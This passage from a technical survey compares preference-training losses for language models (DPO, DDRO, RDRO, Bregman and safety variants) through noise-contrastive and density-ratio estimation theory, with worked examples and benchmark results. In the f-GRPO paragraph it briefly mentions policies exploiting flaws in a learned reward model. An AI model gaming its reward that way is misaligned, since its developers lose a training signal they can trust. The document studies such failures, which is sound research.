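where λ is whatever number makes the total come out right. Here λ is 0.36 and the policy is 0.80, 0.20 and 0, so C disappears entirely. The logistic version of the same method gives about 0.66, 0.28 and 0.06, while DPO at β = 1 gives 0.71, 0.24 and 0.05. The choice of h makes no difference to the optimum when the assumption about the reference holds, but it does when the assumption fails.

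DPO's loss leaves open how much probability goes to responses outside the data. A pointwise loss with a correct assumption also has the advantage of settling this, because the absolute values it fixes as its target sum to one over the responses in the data. This may partly explain why, in Xiao and colleagues' training curves for Mistral-7B, the likelihood of the chosen responses fell less under Direct Imitation Learning than under DPO or SimPO, a variant of DPO with no reference model.

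Their benchmark results are consistent with that account. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, a Llama-3-8B model scored 46.3% after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training on UltraFeedback, a public dataset, lowered the score to 38.7% with DPO and raised it to 49.0% with Direct Imitation Learning. With Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 rated Direct Imitation Learning's answers above the dataset's chosen responses 65% of the time, compared with 59% for DPO's.

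None of these runs tests the assumption about the reference, because none used rejected responses sampled from π_ref. UltraFeedback's responses come from a pool of other models.

### A reference that mixes chosen and rejected responses

Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (DDRO), make a different assumption. They imagine that the reference model writes all the responses and that people then label each one good or bad. If a share t of the responses is good, then

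π_ref = t·π_w + (1 − t)·π_l

Labelled pairs drawn from the reference model satisfy this with t = 1/2, since each pair contributes one response to each group. The same pairs violate the assumption behind Direct Imitation Learning, because the rejected half of the reference model's responses is worse than the full set unless the judge picks at random.

The mixture makes it possible to estimate π_l/π_w without sampling from π_ref. Dividing the equation by π_w and rearranging gives π_l/π_w = (π_ref/π_w − t)/(1 − t). DDRO replaces π_w on the right with the policy, calls the result g, and trains g with the logistic loss on the two sets of labelled responses. At t = 1/2, the loss on a chosen response is log 2 − log(π/π_ref), which is the supervised fine-tuning loss apart from constants. The loss on a rejected response is log 2 − log(2 − π/π_ref), which becomes infinite if the policy makes that response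 twice as likely as the reference model does.

Higuchi and Suzuki saw gradient spikes during training and removed them by passing each response's loss through a log-sigmoid function, which flattens large values. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, argue that this changes the objective, so the theory behind the original loss no longer covers the loss DDRO actually uses.

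At t = 1/2, the modified loss is lowest at 3π_w − 2π_ref, which is three times as far from the reference model as the target is. This holds under the mixture assumption, as long as no probability reaches a limit. For example, if a response makes up 50% of the reference model's output and 55% of the chosen responses, minimizing the original loss gives it a probability of 55%, and minimizing the modified loss gives it 65%.

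Takahashi and colleagues keep the mixture assumption but estimate the ratio the other way up. Their method, relative density ratio optimization (RDRO), matches π/π_ref to

π_w / [t·π_w + (1 − t)·π_l]

Takahashi and colleagues write α for t. The denominator of this ratio contains t·π_w, so the ratio can never exceed 1/t. With t = 1/2, the limit is the same as for the winners in labelled pairs. The logistic loss then uses the rejected responses, with weight 1 − t, and the chosen ones, with weight t, as samples from the reference model. A chosen response therefore counts both as a chosen sample and as a reference sample. The loss pushes its probability up until the policy gives it 1/t times the reference probability, and pushes it down beyond that point. Because a large t keeps the policy near the reference, Takahashi and colleagues treat t as a regularization setting as well as a share.

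If the mixture assumption fails, DDRO's original loss and RDRO both aim at

π_ref(y|x) · π_w(y|x) / [t·π_w(y|x) + (1 − t)·π_l(y|x)]

The mismatch factor is now the reference model's probability divided by the mixture's. As before, the values may not sum to one. The table shows three losses applied to the three-response example, assuming A, B and C are the only possible responses.

| Reference model | DPO, β = 1 | Direct Imitation Learning, least squares | RDRO, t = 1/2 |
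|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the rejected source (0.20, 0.30, 0.50) | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.36, 0.41, 0.23 |
| Equal mixture of the two sources (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | 0.77, 0.19, 0.04 | 0.84, 0.16, 0 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| Uniform | 0.71, 0.24, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.20, 0 | 0.53, 0.35, 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned on the chosen responses (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.85, 0.14, 0.01 | 0.85, 0.14, 0.01 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.03 |

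The reference that lets one method recover π_w prevents the other from doing so. If the reference is the rejected source, RDRO falls well short of recovering the chosen distribution, and even ranks B above A. Adding a fourth response that neither source ever produces makes this worse. The RDRO loss is then lowest when A, B and C have probabilities of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.17, and the unlabelled fourth response has the remaining 0.23.

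RDRO's errors are limited because the ratio has a maximum value. With the fine-tuned reference that the DPO paper recommends, RDRO overshoots the chosen distribution less than the other two losses. A developer with sourced pairs could make the mixture assumption roughly true by fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen and rejected responses together.

### What "statistically consistent" promises

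An estimator is statistically consistent if it converges to the true answer as the data grow. Higuchi and Suzuki prove that DDRO's original loss is consistent. They argue that DPO is not, because it assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which real judges may not follow. Takahashi and colleagues prove consistency for RDRO. In both papers the "true" preference is π_w, the distribution of responses that annotators labelled as good.

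Developers don't always want that target. In the earlier example, the source is uniform over two responses and the judge picks A in 90% of comparisons between them, so A makes up 70% of the chosen responses. RDRO converges to 70% and DPO to 90%, and each is correct for the quantity it estimates. According to its derivation, the least-squares form of Direct Imitation Learning should converge to 70%, but it converges to 90% here because its assumption about the rejected responses is false.

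Takahashi and colleagues give cyclic preferences as the standard example of preferences that Bradley-Terry cannot model. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no set of rewards reproduces the judge's choices, and no policy can represent the cycle either. If the source generates the three responses equally often and the judge favors the winner of each pair with the same probability, each response wins equally often and π_w is uniform. With a uniform reference, RDRO and DPO then both end at this uniform policy.

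Both proofs depend on the mixture assumption. If the reference model is not that mixture, more data bring the policy closer to the wrong distribution. The guarantees are also of little use for long responses at realistic sample sizes. DDRO's error bound contains the factor 1/p², where p is the smallest probability that π_w gives to any response it can produce. If a 200-token answer has a probability of 10^−60, that factor is at least 10^120.

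RDRO's bound does not contain this factor, and Takahashi and colleagues rightly count that as an improvement. But both bounds measure error as the squared difference between two probabilities. Two policies that give every long answer a probability of at most 10^−60 differ by at most 10^−120 on this measure, even if they never give the same answer.

### How the mixture methods perform

Higuchi and Suzuki trained three Pythia models and LLaMA 7B with DDRO and compared it with KTO and BCO, two earlier methods that also learn from single responses labelled good or bad. DDRO matched or beat both on four of five benchmarks, and KTO was slightly ahead on the fifth. When they split a paired dataset into single responses, DDRO did about as well as DPO on the intact pairs, or slightly better.

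Takahashi and colleagues used newer models, Qwen 2.5 Instruct and Llama 3 Instruct in two sizes each, and two datasets. UF-G, a subset of UltraFeedback, has 6,088 good and 9,644 bad responses, with only one response per prompt. MIX-14K was made by splitting 6,750 pairs, so each prompt has one good and one bad response. They set t to the share of good responses, which is 0.39 for UF-G and 0.5 for MIX-14K, and trained for one pass over the data with three random seeds. The scores below are average win rates in percent against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers and the scores are corrected for its bias toward longer ones. DPO and SimPO trained on the intact pairs behind MIX-14K.

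| Data and method | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-G: KTO | 5.2 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| UF-G: DDRO | 5.4 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 15.7 |
| UF-G: RDRO | 5.6 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 17.3 |
| MIX-14K: KTO | 5.3 | 8.2 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| MIX-14K: DDRO | 5.2 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 17.3 |
| MIX-14K: RDRO | 5.3 | 8.8 | 12.7 | 17.1 |
| Pairs: DPO | 7.1 | 12.4 | 10.1 | 16.0 |
| Pairs: SimPO | 6.6 | 12.6 | 9.8 | 15.9 |

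RDRO clearly beat DDRO on UF-G with the Llama models and tied with it on MIX-14K. DPO scored well above RDRO on both Qwen models and below it on both Llama models. Takahashi and colleagues describe RDRO as competitive with the pairwise methods on the larger models, but the results differ more by model family than by size. DPO beat RDRO 12.4 to 8.8 on Qwen 3B but lost to it on Llama 3B, which is about the same size. With only two families, it is hard to say why.

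On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Llama 8B scored 0.70 after training on UF-G with RDRO, 0.62 with DDRO and 0.19 with KTO. In the same runs, DDRO moved the policy's log-ratios much further from zero than RDRO did, for both good and bad responses. This is the kind of overshoot expected from DDRO's modified loss.

The win rates hardly depended on t. On UF-G, RDRO beat DDRO at every value that Takahashi and colleagues tried, and on MIX-14K the two stayed close. This is useful in practice, but it isn't evidence that the mixture assumption holds. When training begins, the policy equals the reference model, and RDRO's gradient raises the average log-probability of the good responses and lowers that of the bad ones, each with weight (1 − t)/2. So t changes only the size of the first step, and the AdamW optimizer largely cancels such scaling.

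DPO, DDRO and Direct Imitation Learning also start in this direction on the same data. One pass over UF-G at their batch size takes about 123 steps with a small learning rate, which is probably too few for the optima in the earlier table to matter much.

Takahashi and colleagues state that using the same t for every prompt is a limitation. A reference model may answer nearly every easy question well and nearly every hard one badly, and they accept that their datasets can violate the assumption in this way. They suggest using a small model to estimate t for each prompt. A larger violation is that the reference models in these experiments cannot have written the responses in UltraFeedback, which dates from 2023, before Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 existed. The scores therefore show that the loss is a good training procedure even though its assumption is false.

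### Ratios within a pair

Bregman Preference Optimization, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, avoids assumptions about where the responses came from. Its ratio is the judge's odds for a given pair:

P(y_l beats y_w | x) / P(y_w beats y_l | x)

The model's version of this ratio is R = [π(y_l|x)π_ref(y_w|x) / (π(y_w|x)π_ref(y_l|x))]^β. The contrast samples are the same pairs in reverse order, and swapping the two responses turns R into 1/R. The general Bregman loss therefore becomes the average over the dataset of R·h′(R) − h(R) − h′(1/R). Normalizing constants cancel, as they do in DPO, and the logistic choice of h gives exactly the DPO loss.

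All members of this family have the same optimum as DPO if some policy can match the odds of every pair. They also depend on the reference model as DPO does, including through the mismatch factor when the pairs are sourced. If no policy can match every pair, for instance because preferences are cyclic, the choice of h determines which compromise is optimal.

In practice, the choice of h changes how much weight each pair gets. DPO gives a pair less weight as the policy ranks it correctly by a wider margin. Kim and colleagues' preferred h, a scaled version of Basu's power divergence, has a setting λ that can maintain or increase the weight on such pairs. With Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred this version's answers to the dataset's chosen responses 57.0% of the time, compared with 48.5% for DPO, and the answers were also more varied than DPO's.

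Their best-known result is a 55.9% length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They got it by applying the same h to SimPO, which scored 53.7% on its own. SimPO has no reference model, so this result is not evidence for any particular way of choosing one.

### Harmful responses as the contrast

In safety training, the rejected responses are often harmful answers. Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, interpret common alignment losses as estimates of how far apart the safe and harmful distributions are. In their account, the KTO loss estimates the total variation distance and the BCO loss estimates the Jensen-Shannon divergence. They also propose KLDO, a loss that estimates the KL divergence.

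They prove alignment consistency, which means that after convergence the policy gives more probability to responses from the preferred distribution. This is a weaker claim than Higuchi and Suzuki's, since it does not establish which distribution the policy reaches.

For a single prompt, the usual formula for estimating a KL divergence from samples reaches its maximum when the score is log[π_w/π_l] plus any constant. If the score is the policy's log-ratio to the reference model, the policy is again proportional to π_ref·π_w/π_l. A source of harmful answers almost never refuses, so refusals have a very high ratio, and the policy is therefore predicted to refuse more often than the safe source does. Harmful answers of a kind that the harmful source never writes get no penalty.

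Haldar and colleagues also report that aligned models separate safe and harmful prompts more clearly in their representations, and that greater separation goes with fewer successful attacks. Both effects were stronger with datasets that contrast compliance with refusal than with ordinary preference data.

*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adapts Bregman Preference Optimization to safety. The ratio in its title's phrase "density ratio matching" is the odds that a judge finds one response more helpful than the other, not a ratio against a distribution of harmful responses. A separate label marks each response as safe or unsafe. The target is proportional to π_ref·exp[(r − C·s)/β], where r is the helpfulness reward, s is 1 for unsafe responses and C is the penalty. BSO therefore assumes that helpfulness judgments follow Bradley-Terry, but it does not require the reference model to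 resemble the source of the responses.

A large C makes training unstable, so Nguyen and colleagues edit the preference pairs first and then train with a moderate C. They swap the two responses if only the preferred one is unsafe, and delete the pair if both are. Their proof covers the loss on the original labels. After a swap, the labels no longer show which response was more helpful, so the loss estimates different odds and the proof does not directly apply. Also, if an unsafe response appears only in a deleted pair, the loss no longer penalizes it.

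In tests with Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, trained on about 27,000 pairs, BSO scored higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness than four baselines, including SafeDPO, which corresponds to the logistic choice of h. The gains depend on tuning the penalty. For the Qwen model, the best value was 30, and harmlessness dropped at values of 40 and above.

### Token-level and on-policy versions

The same group's *TokenRatio* (2026) applies ratio matching to individual tokens. It assumes that at each position the next token of the chosen response is preferred to the next token of the rejected one with a Bradley-Terry probability. In one version, a token's score is the expected reward if the reference model writes the rest of the response, so the reference model also defines what counts as a good token. Because the two tokens follow different prefixes, terms that depend only on the prefix no longer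 cancel, and the method estimates a correction for them at every position.

The assumption is strong because a rejected answer may go wrong only in its last sentence, yet every earlier token counts as the loser of a comparison. The model also multiplies the token-level probabilities to get the chance that one partial response beats another. Two identical ten-token responses would then each have a 1 in 1,024 chance of beating the other, although the two chances should add up to one.

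The method still did well. Averaged over six benchmarks, Llama 3 8B scored 70.5 with the better version of the method, 66.2 with DPO and 65.7 with Bregman Preference Optimization. The order was the same for Mistral 7B, with scores of 61.0, 59.3 and 58.3. The sequence-level Bregman loss did slightly worse than plain DPO in these tests, although Kim and colleagues found it better on dialogue and summarization.

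*f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) extends Haldar and colleagues' view to reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers. It builds on GRPO, which compares several answers the current policy writes to the same prompt. The good and bad samples therefore both come from the policy, and their distributions shift as it learns. The paper proves that its losses raise the expected reward, and reports better mathematical reasoning than with GRPO in models of up to 7 billion parameters. A hybrid version, which also uses fixed preference data, reduced exploitation of flaws in a learned reward model during safety training.

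## Which contrast distributions give accurate estimates

The optima described so far assume unlimited data, which lets noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) recover the data distribution from any noise that covers it. With a finite sample, the choice of noise can change the error by many orders of magnitude. Most of the theory on this choice comes from NCE, where the noise density is known.

### The size of the error

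Gutmann and Hyvärinen prove that NCE converges to the true parameters if the data distribution belongs to the model family and three conditions hold. The noise must have nonzero probability wherever the data does. The average loss on the sample must converge to its expected value uniformly over all parameter settings. The comparison with the noise must also carry some information about every parameter, a condition made precise in the formula for the error.

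Take a model with a single parameter θ. Let g(y) be the rate at which log p_model(y) changes as θ changes, measured at the true value of θ. Statisticians call this the score. Let w(y) be the correct probability that a sample y came from the noise:

w(y) = ν·p_noise(y) / [p_data(y) + ν·p_noise(y)]

Here ν is the number of noise samples per data sample. Write J for the average of w·g² over the data, and m for the average of w·g. With n data samples, the mean squared error of the estimate is approximately

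(1/n) · [1/J − (1 + 1/ν) · m²/J²]

With several parameters, J becomes a matrix and m a vector, and the third condition is that J has an inverse.

Each data sample contributes g² to the information J, weighted by w. If only the data source could have produced a sample, w is close to zero and the sample contributes almost nothing, so NCE learns mainly from data that a good classifier could still mistake for noise.

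When the noise distribution equals the data distribution, w is the same everywhere, and a normalized model's error is 1 + 1/ν times that of maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood has the lowest error possible for an unbiased estimator in large samples. The error is therefore twice the minimum with one noise sample per data sample (ν = 1) and 10% above it with ten. As ν grows further, w approaches 1 everywhere and the choice of noise affects the error less and less.

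Gutmann and Hyvärinen therefore advised using noise that resembles the data in some respect, such as its covariance, and as many noise samples as the computer can handle. They reasoned that if the noise is too different from the data, the classifier can succeed without learning much about the data. They also required the noise to be easy to sample and have a known density.

### The best noise is not the data distribution

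The ideal noise is generally not the data distribution itself, although their advice suggests it would be. Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022) showed this in *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think*. Many researchers had assumed the two were the same, partly because generative adversarial networks work by training a generator until a classifier can no longer tell its output from the data.

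They fixed the total number of data and noise samples, since computation is now often scarcer than data, and looked for the noise that minimizes the error. The general problem has no convenient solution even for a one-dimensional Gaussian, so they solved limiting cases. If nearly all the samples are noise, the best noise for a one-parameter model is

p_noise(y) ∝ p_data(y) · |g(y)|

The same formula holds if the noise can differ only infinitesimally from the data distribution. For the opposite limit, in which nearly all the samples are data, they conjecture that the noise should sit entirely on the points where p_data·g² is largest, and only on points that share the same value of g.

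For estimating the mean of a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, g(y) = y, and the formula gives a noise density that is zero at the mean and peaks one standard deviation to either side. Samples near the mean carry little information about a small shift in it, because the shift hardly changes the density there. As the proportion of samples that are data approaches one, the noise collapses to a single point, at either √2 or −√2. This contradicts the requirement that noise cover the data, and Chehab and colleagues interpret the result as a first approximation to what one should do with very few noise samples.

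Even among noise distributions from the same family as the data, the best choice was rarely the data distribution itself. The best Gaussian noise for estimating the variance of a Gaussian has 3.84 times the data's variance. The best noise for estimating a weak positive correlation between two variables has a negative correlation. The best share of noise samples was usually below half, although it is exactly half when noise and data have the same distribution.

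Noise that follows p_data·|g| gives a limited gain in accuracy over noise that follows the data distribution. For the Gaussian mean with equal numbers of data and noise samples, the error formula gives 2 times the maximum-likelihood error when the noise follows the data distribution and about 1.57 times when it follows p_data·|g|. With ten noise samples per data sample, these factors fall to 1.10 and about 1.06. In simulations on a Gaussian mean, variance and correlation, p_data·|g| gave more accurate estimates than the data distribution across the range of noise shares.

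Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvarinen (2023), in *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning*, extend the theory to models with an unknown normalizing constant, but are cautious about its practical value. Computing the best noise requires the score of the distribution one wants to estimate, and sampling from that noise may be harder than sampling from the data. The old intuition that the data distribution is the best noise is exactly right when the normalizing constant is the only unknown, because the score is then the same everywhere.

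The 2023 paper also reports Uehara, Matsuda and Komaki's result that, for any fixed noise distribution and proportion of noise, the logistic loss has the lowest large-sample error of the Bregman losses. So when another choice of h scores better on a benchmark, as in Bregman Preference Optimization, the reason is probably not that it estimates the ratio more accurately with large samples.

Noise that roughly resembles the data performs nearly as well as the best noise, but noise far from the data performs much worse.

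### Ratios too large for the sample

Suppose the chosen source gives a certain response 10% of the time, and a developer has 1,000 samples from it and 1,000 from a contrast source. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens as the response gets rarer in the contrast source.

| Probability under the contrast source | True ratio | Expected occurrences in 1,000 contrast samples | Chance of no occurrence |
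|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10 | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.0001% | 100,000 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

The last two rows usually produce the same data, with about 100 occurrences among the chosen samples and none among the contrast samples. Counting then gives an infinite ratio in both cases, although one true ratio is a hundred times the other. With N samples from each source, the chosen count is at most N and any nonzero contrast count is at least 1, so the ratio of the counts is either infinite or at most N.

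Long responses easily exceed this limit. Suppose the chosen source gives each token of its own answers a log-probability 0.1 higher on average than the contrast source does, or about 1.1 times the probability. After 200 tokens, the log-ratio is 20 and the ratio is about 485 million. Even if all 170,000 comparisons in Anthropic's dialogue dataset answered the same prompt, they would reach their limit after about 120 tokens. Preference datasets often have just one rejected response per prompt.

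A network can estimate larger ratios than counting can because it generalizes. If it can learn how wording, length or correctness affects the ratio across many responses, it doesn't need repeated samples of any one response. But the data then provide no check on its estimate for any particular long response, so the accuracy of that estimate depends on how well the network generalizes.

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this failure the density chasm. They found that classifiers usually estimate ratios well when the KL divergence between the distributions is below about 20 nats (the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms), and often badly above that. The 200-token example is at this threshold.

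In the simplest demonstration, one Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1 and the other one millionth. The model has a single parameter and can represent the true ratio exactly, and a grid search rules out optimization problems. With 10,000 samples, the estimate was still far off, and the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially. The KL divergence here is only about 13 nats, so estimates can fail even below the rough guide of 20.

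Errors in estimating a large ratio barely affect the classifier's loss. If the correct log-odds for a data sample are 20 and the classifier outputs 10, its loss on that sample is only 0.000045, even though its estimate of the ratio is too small by a factor of 22,000. Sampling error in the rest of the data easily outweighs such a small loss.

Rhodes and colleagues' remedy is to divide the gap into steps. They construct intermediate distributions p_1, p_2 and so on between the two ends, train a classifier on each neighbouring pair, and multiply the results:

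p_0/p_m = (p_0/p_1) · (p_1/p_2) · … · (p_{m−1}/p_m)

Ten steps of 2 nats each cover 20 nats, so each step involves typical ratios of only about 7. The intermediate samples blend a sample from one end with a sample from the other, either by taking a weighted sum or by replacing some coordinates at each step. Replacing coordinates also works for discrete data.

On the two Gaussians, this telescoping method did better with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000. It gave accurate estimates up to 80 nats for 320-dimensional Gaussians and up to about 35 nats for grids of written characters treated as discrete variables. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) addresses the same problem with a classifier that distinguishes several distributions at once.

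Their experiment on images of handwritten digits separates the effect of the noise from that of the method. Gaussian noise fitted to the images scored 2.01 bits per dimension, where lower is better. A model that NCE trained against this noise scored between 1.96 and 2.01, so it had learned almost nothing, while the telescoping model scored between 1.35 and 1.39. When the noise was a neural density model that already scored 1.12, both methods reached about 1.09, so by this measure a good contrast distribution made the intermediate steps nearly unnecessary.

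A weakness of telescoping is that each classifier trains on samples from two neighbouring distributions, but the final product evaluates all the classifiers on the same input, which is unlike the training data for most of them. Rhodes and colleagues did not find this to be a problem in their experiments, and suspect that sharing parameters between the classifiers helped. RDRO instead avoids huge ratios by mixing chosen responses into the denominator, which gives the ratio a maximum.

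### Flat losses and many dimensions

Distant noise also makes optimization harder, even with unlimited data. *Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation* (Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) proves this for two one-dimensional Gaussians with variance 1 and means a distance R apart. Training starts with the model equal to the noise, where the loss is log 2, about 0.69. At the optimum the loss is about exp(−R²/8), or roughly 0.000004 when R = 10.

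The loss surface is almost flat near the optimum. For R = 10, its curvature is at least 50 at the start of training and at most 0.000015 at the optimum. Gradient descent needs small steps to remain stable where the surface is steep, but those steps make almost no progress where it is flat. Liu and colleagues show that the number of steps needed grows exponentially with R². Newton's method, which takes curvature into account, has the same problem with standard step sizes.

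Rescaling every gradient to length one is a simple remedy for this flatness. Liu and colleagues also propose replacing the logistic loss with an exponential one. They prove that, with both changes, the number of steps grows only polynomially with the distance between the parameters for a broad class of distributions. On synthetic data and handwritten digits, rescaled gradients worked better than ordinary gradient descent with either loss. Developers usually train language models with AdamW, which also rescales gradients, so flatness is probably a smaller obstacle for these models than the shortage of samples.

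Better optimization does not fix that shortage. In *Pitfalls of Gaussians as a noise distribution in NCE*, Lee, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2022) studied noise that follows the old advice closely, a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the data. Their data have independent coordinates with density proportional to exp(−y⁴/σ⁴), which has a single peak and thinner tails than a Gaussian. They prove that the mean squared error of NCE can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. In simulations with 500 data samples and between 70 and 120 dimensions, the logarithm of the error rose almost linearly with dimension.

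This happens because small mismatches in each coordinate multiply. The Bhattacharyya coefficient measures the overlap between two distributions, from 0 when they have nothing in common to 1 when they are identical. In Lee and colleagues' example, where the distributions have the same mean and covariance, the coefficient is about 0.99 for a single coordinate, 0.39 for 100 coordinates, and 0.00007 for 1,000.

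Text resembles this example in that the probability of a response is a product over its tokens. If two sources had an overlap of 0.99 at each of 500 independent tokens, their overlap over whole responses would be below 0.01. Real tokens are not independent, and the theorem concerns a specific family of continuous distributions, so its rate does not apply to text. Even so, two language models with similar next-token predictions may have little overlap over whole responses.

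### What carries over to language models

NCE's main advantage is that it can fit models whose probabilities don't sum to one, but a language model's probabilities already do. If the goal is to copy the chosen distribution, π_w, a developer can fine-tune on the chosen responses, which is maximum likelihood. With a large sample and a correct model, no contrast distribution gives a more accurate estimate. Even in the most favourable textbook case, where β = 1 and the chosen, rejected and reference distributions are all equal, a short calculation shows that the pairwise loss has twice the error of fine-tuning. Rejected responses are useful when the target is something other than π_w, such as a policy that overshoots it or one that follows a judge's reward.

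The exact numbers in the NCE theorems do not carry over either. The theorems assume large samples and a model family that contains the true distribution, whereas a preference dataset has perhaps hundreds of thousands of pairs for billions of parameters. If no setting of the parameters is exactly right, the estimate converges to an approximation that depends on the noise distribution. The role of w is the most likely to carry over. A comparison adds little information if the classifier already gets it right with confidence, and DPO likewise gives such pairs little weight.

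In sourced pairs from very unequal models, such as Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, the responses probably differ in length, layout and fluency as well as accuracy. Training will probably pick up the easiest of these differences first. If that difference is enough to separate most pairs, the loss becomes small before the policy has learned much from the subtler ones.

NCE also requires the noise density, which in preference training is the density of the rejected responses. A developer can compute this density if the responses come from an open-weight model, and can otherwise fit another model to them. Chehab and colleagues report that Uehara's group reduced the variance of ordinary NCE by replacing the true noise density with an estimate fitted to the noise samples. That result assumes a good parametric model of the noise. With a language model, any systematic error in the fit would enter the target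 as a mismatch factor.

Another difference is that a language model defines a separate distribution for each prompt. Ma and Collins (2018) analyze how this affects NCE in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*. They compare a binary loss, which classifies each response as data or noise, with a ranking loss, which picks out the real response from a group that also contains K noise samples. For unnormalized scores s(x,y), the model's probabilities are exp(s(x,y))/Z(x), and the normalizer Z(x) may differ between prompts.

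The ranking loss compares responses to the same prompt, so the normalizer Z(x) cancels. Ma and Collins prove that minimizing this loss recovers the correct distribution for any K, as long as the model can represent that distribution. The binary loss needs the stronger assumption that Z(x) is the same for all prompts. In their counterexample with two prompts and two responses, the true odds of the responses to one prompt are 1 to 3, but the binary loss estimate converges to 3 to 7 as the amount of data grows.

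The pairwise loss in DPO is a ranking loss with K = 1, so it identifies log[π/π_ref] only up to a constant for each prompt. If the data cover every response, the requirement that probabilities sum to one determines the constant. If they don't, the constant depends on how much probability the policy gives to unseen responses, which the DPO loss does not determine.

Both losses approach the accuracy of maximum likelihood as K increases. Ma and Collins bound the remaining gap by a constant divided by K for the binary loss and by a constant divided by √K for the ranking loss. They also trained small language models on the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. With the largest network, the binary loss reached 75.9 and the ranking loss 77.5 at K = 1,600, while maximum likelihood reached 78.4. They infer that the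 network was flexible enough to make its normalizer nearly constant by itself. When they added a penalty that encouraged a nearly constant normalizer, the ranking loss improved to 75.0, the lowest of these scores.

These models predicted one word at a time, and their noise samples came from a known distribution over the vocabulary. The vocabulary has about 10,000 words, and 1,600 noise samples include many of the common ones. A single rejected answer covers far less of the space of possible answers, so the experiment is better evidence about the treatment of normalizers than about DPO's accuracy on long text.

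### Identical chosen and rejected distributions

NCE theory and experience with DPO seem to conflict on contrast samples that have the same distribution as the data. Such noise is close to the best choice in NCE, but in DPO the policy learns nothing when the rejected responses have the same distribution as the chosen ones.

In both cases the classifier learns that the ratio is 1 everywhere. NCE then multiplies this ratio by the known noise density, which gives the data distribution because the noise and data distributions are the same. DPO multiplies it by the reference model instead, so the policy stays equal to the reference model regardless of what the two sources wrote.

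In the three-response example, suppose the chosen and rejected sources both give A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. NCE with this known noise distribution returns those probabilities, while DPO with a uniform reference returns one third for each response at every β. If the reference model also had the sources' probabilities, DPO would return them too, but the policy would have had them before training began. NCE's ideal case likewise assumes that the statistician already has a formula for the data distribution. That case is useful as a limit because it shows that the noise distribution can approach the data distribution without loss of accuracy.

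Both responses of a labelled pair can still come from one model, because the chosen and rejected distributions will differ as long as the judge's choices carry information.

For sourced pairs, the most informative contrast source differs clearly from the chosen source but still produces the same responses often enough to count. Suppose again that a response has a 10% probability under the chosen source, and that each source provides 1,000 samples. If the response also has a 10% probability under the contrast source, the log-ratio is 0 and counting estimates it with a typical error of 0.13. At 5%, the log-ratio is 0.69 and the error is 0.17. At 1%, the log-ratio is 2.3 and the error is 0.33, so the log-ratio has grown faster than the error. At 0.1%, the response is expected to occur only once in the contrast samples, and more than a third of datasets contain no occurrences.

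A small β magnifies errors in the estimated ratio. The optimal policy's log-ratio to the reference is the estimated log[π_w/π_l] divided by β, so at β = 0.1 an error of 0.13 becomes 1.3. If training ran to the optimum with two identical sources, sampling error alone could change the odds of a response by a factor of nearly 4. Stopping training early limits this effect, as it does for other overshoots.

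### Coverage in offline preference learning

Alignment theorists have studied the same problem under the name of coverage. NCE requires noise wherever there are data. In preference training, the data must cover the responses the trained policy might give, but the policy can move into regions with no data.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analyse labelled pairs whose responses both come from the reference model, with a bounded reward and a Bradley-Terry judge. They define global coverage as the existence of a constant C such that, for every policy π, every prompt and every response,

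π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ C

They prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient to guarantee that offline contrastive methods such as DPO converge to the best policy. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs a much weaker condition. The inequality has to hold only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, because the penalty keeps the policy within that range.

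A language model gives every response some probability, so global coverage always holds for some C, though C may be enormous. The condition includes policies that always give the same response, so if the reference model gives some 200-token response a probability of 10^−60, C must be at least 10^60. As with the NCE results, the guarantee is valid with unlimited data but useless at realistic sample sizes.

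The weaker condition can be demanding too. Song and colleagues calculate that a policy within a KL divergence of ε from the reference can still give a response exp(ε/π(y|x)) times its reference probability. With ε = 1 and a response that the policy gives 10% of the time, this factor is about 22,000. They therefore have to assume that the constant for nearby policies is reasonably small, which a KL penalty alone does not ensure.

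When coverage fails, a policy trained offline can have an infinite KL divergence from the reference model, even though DPO is derived from an objective that penalizes this divergence. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem by showing that the optimum of DPO leaves the probability of unseen responses undetermined.

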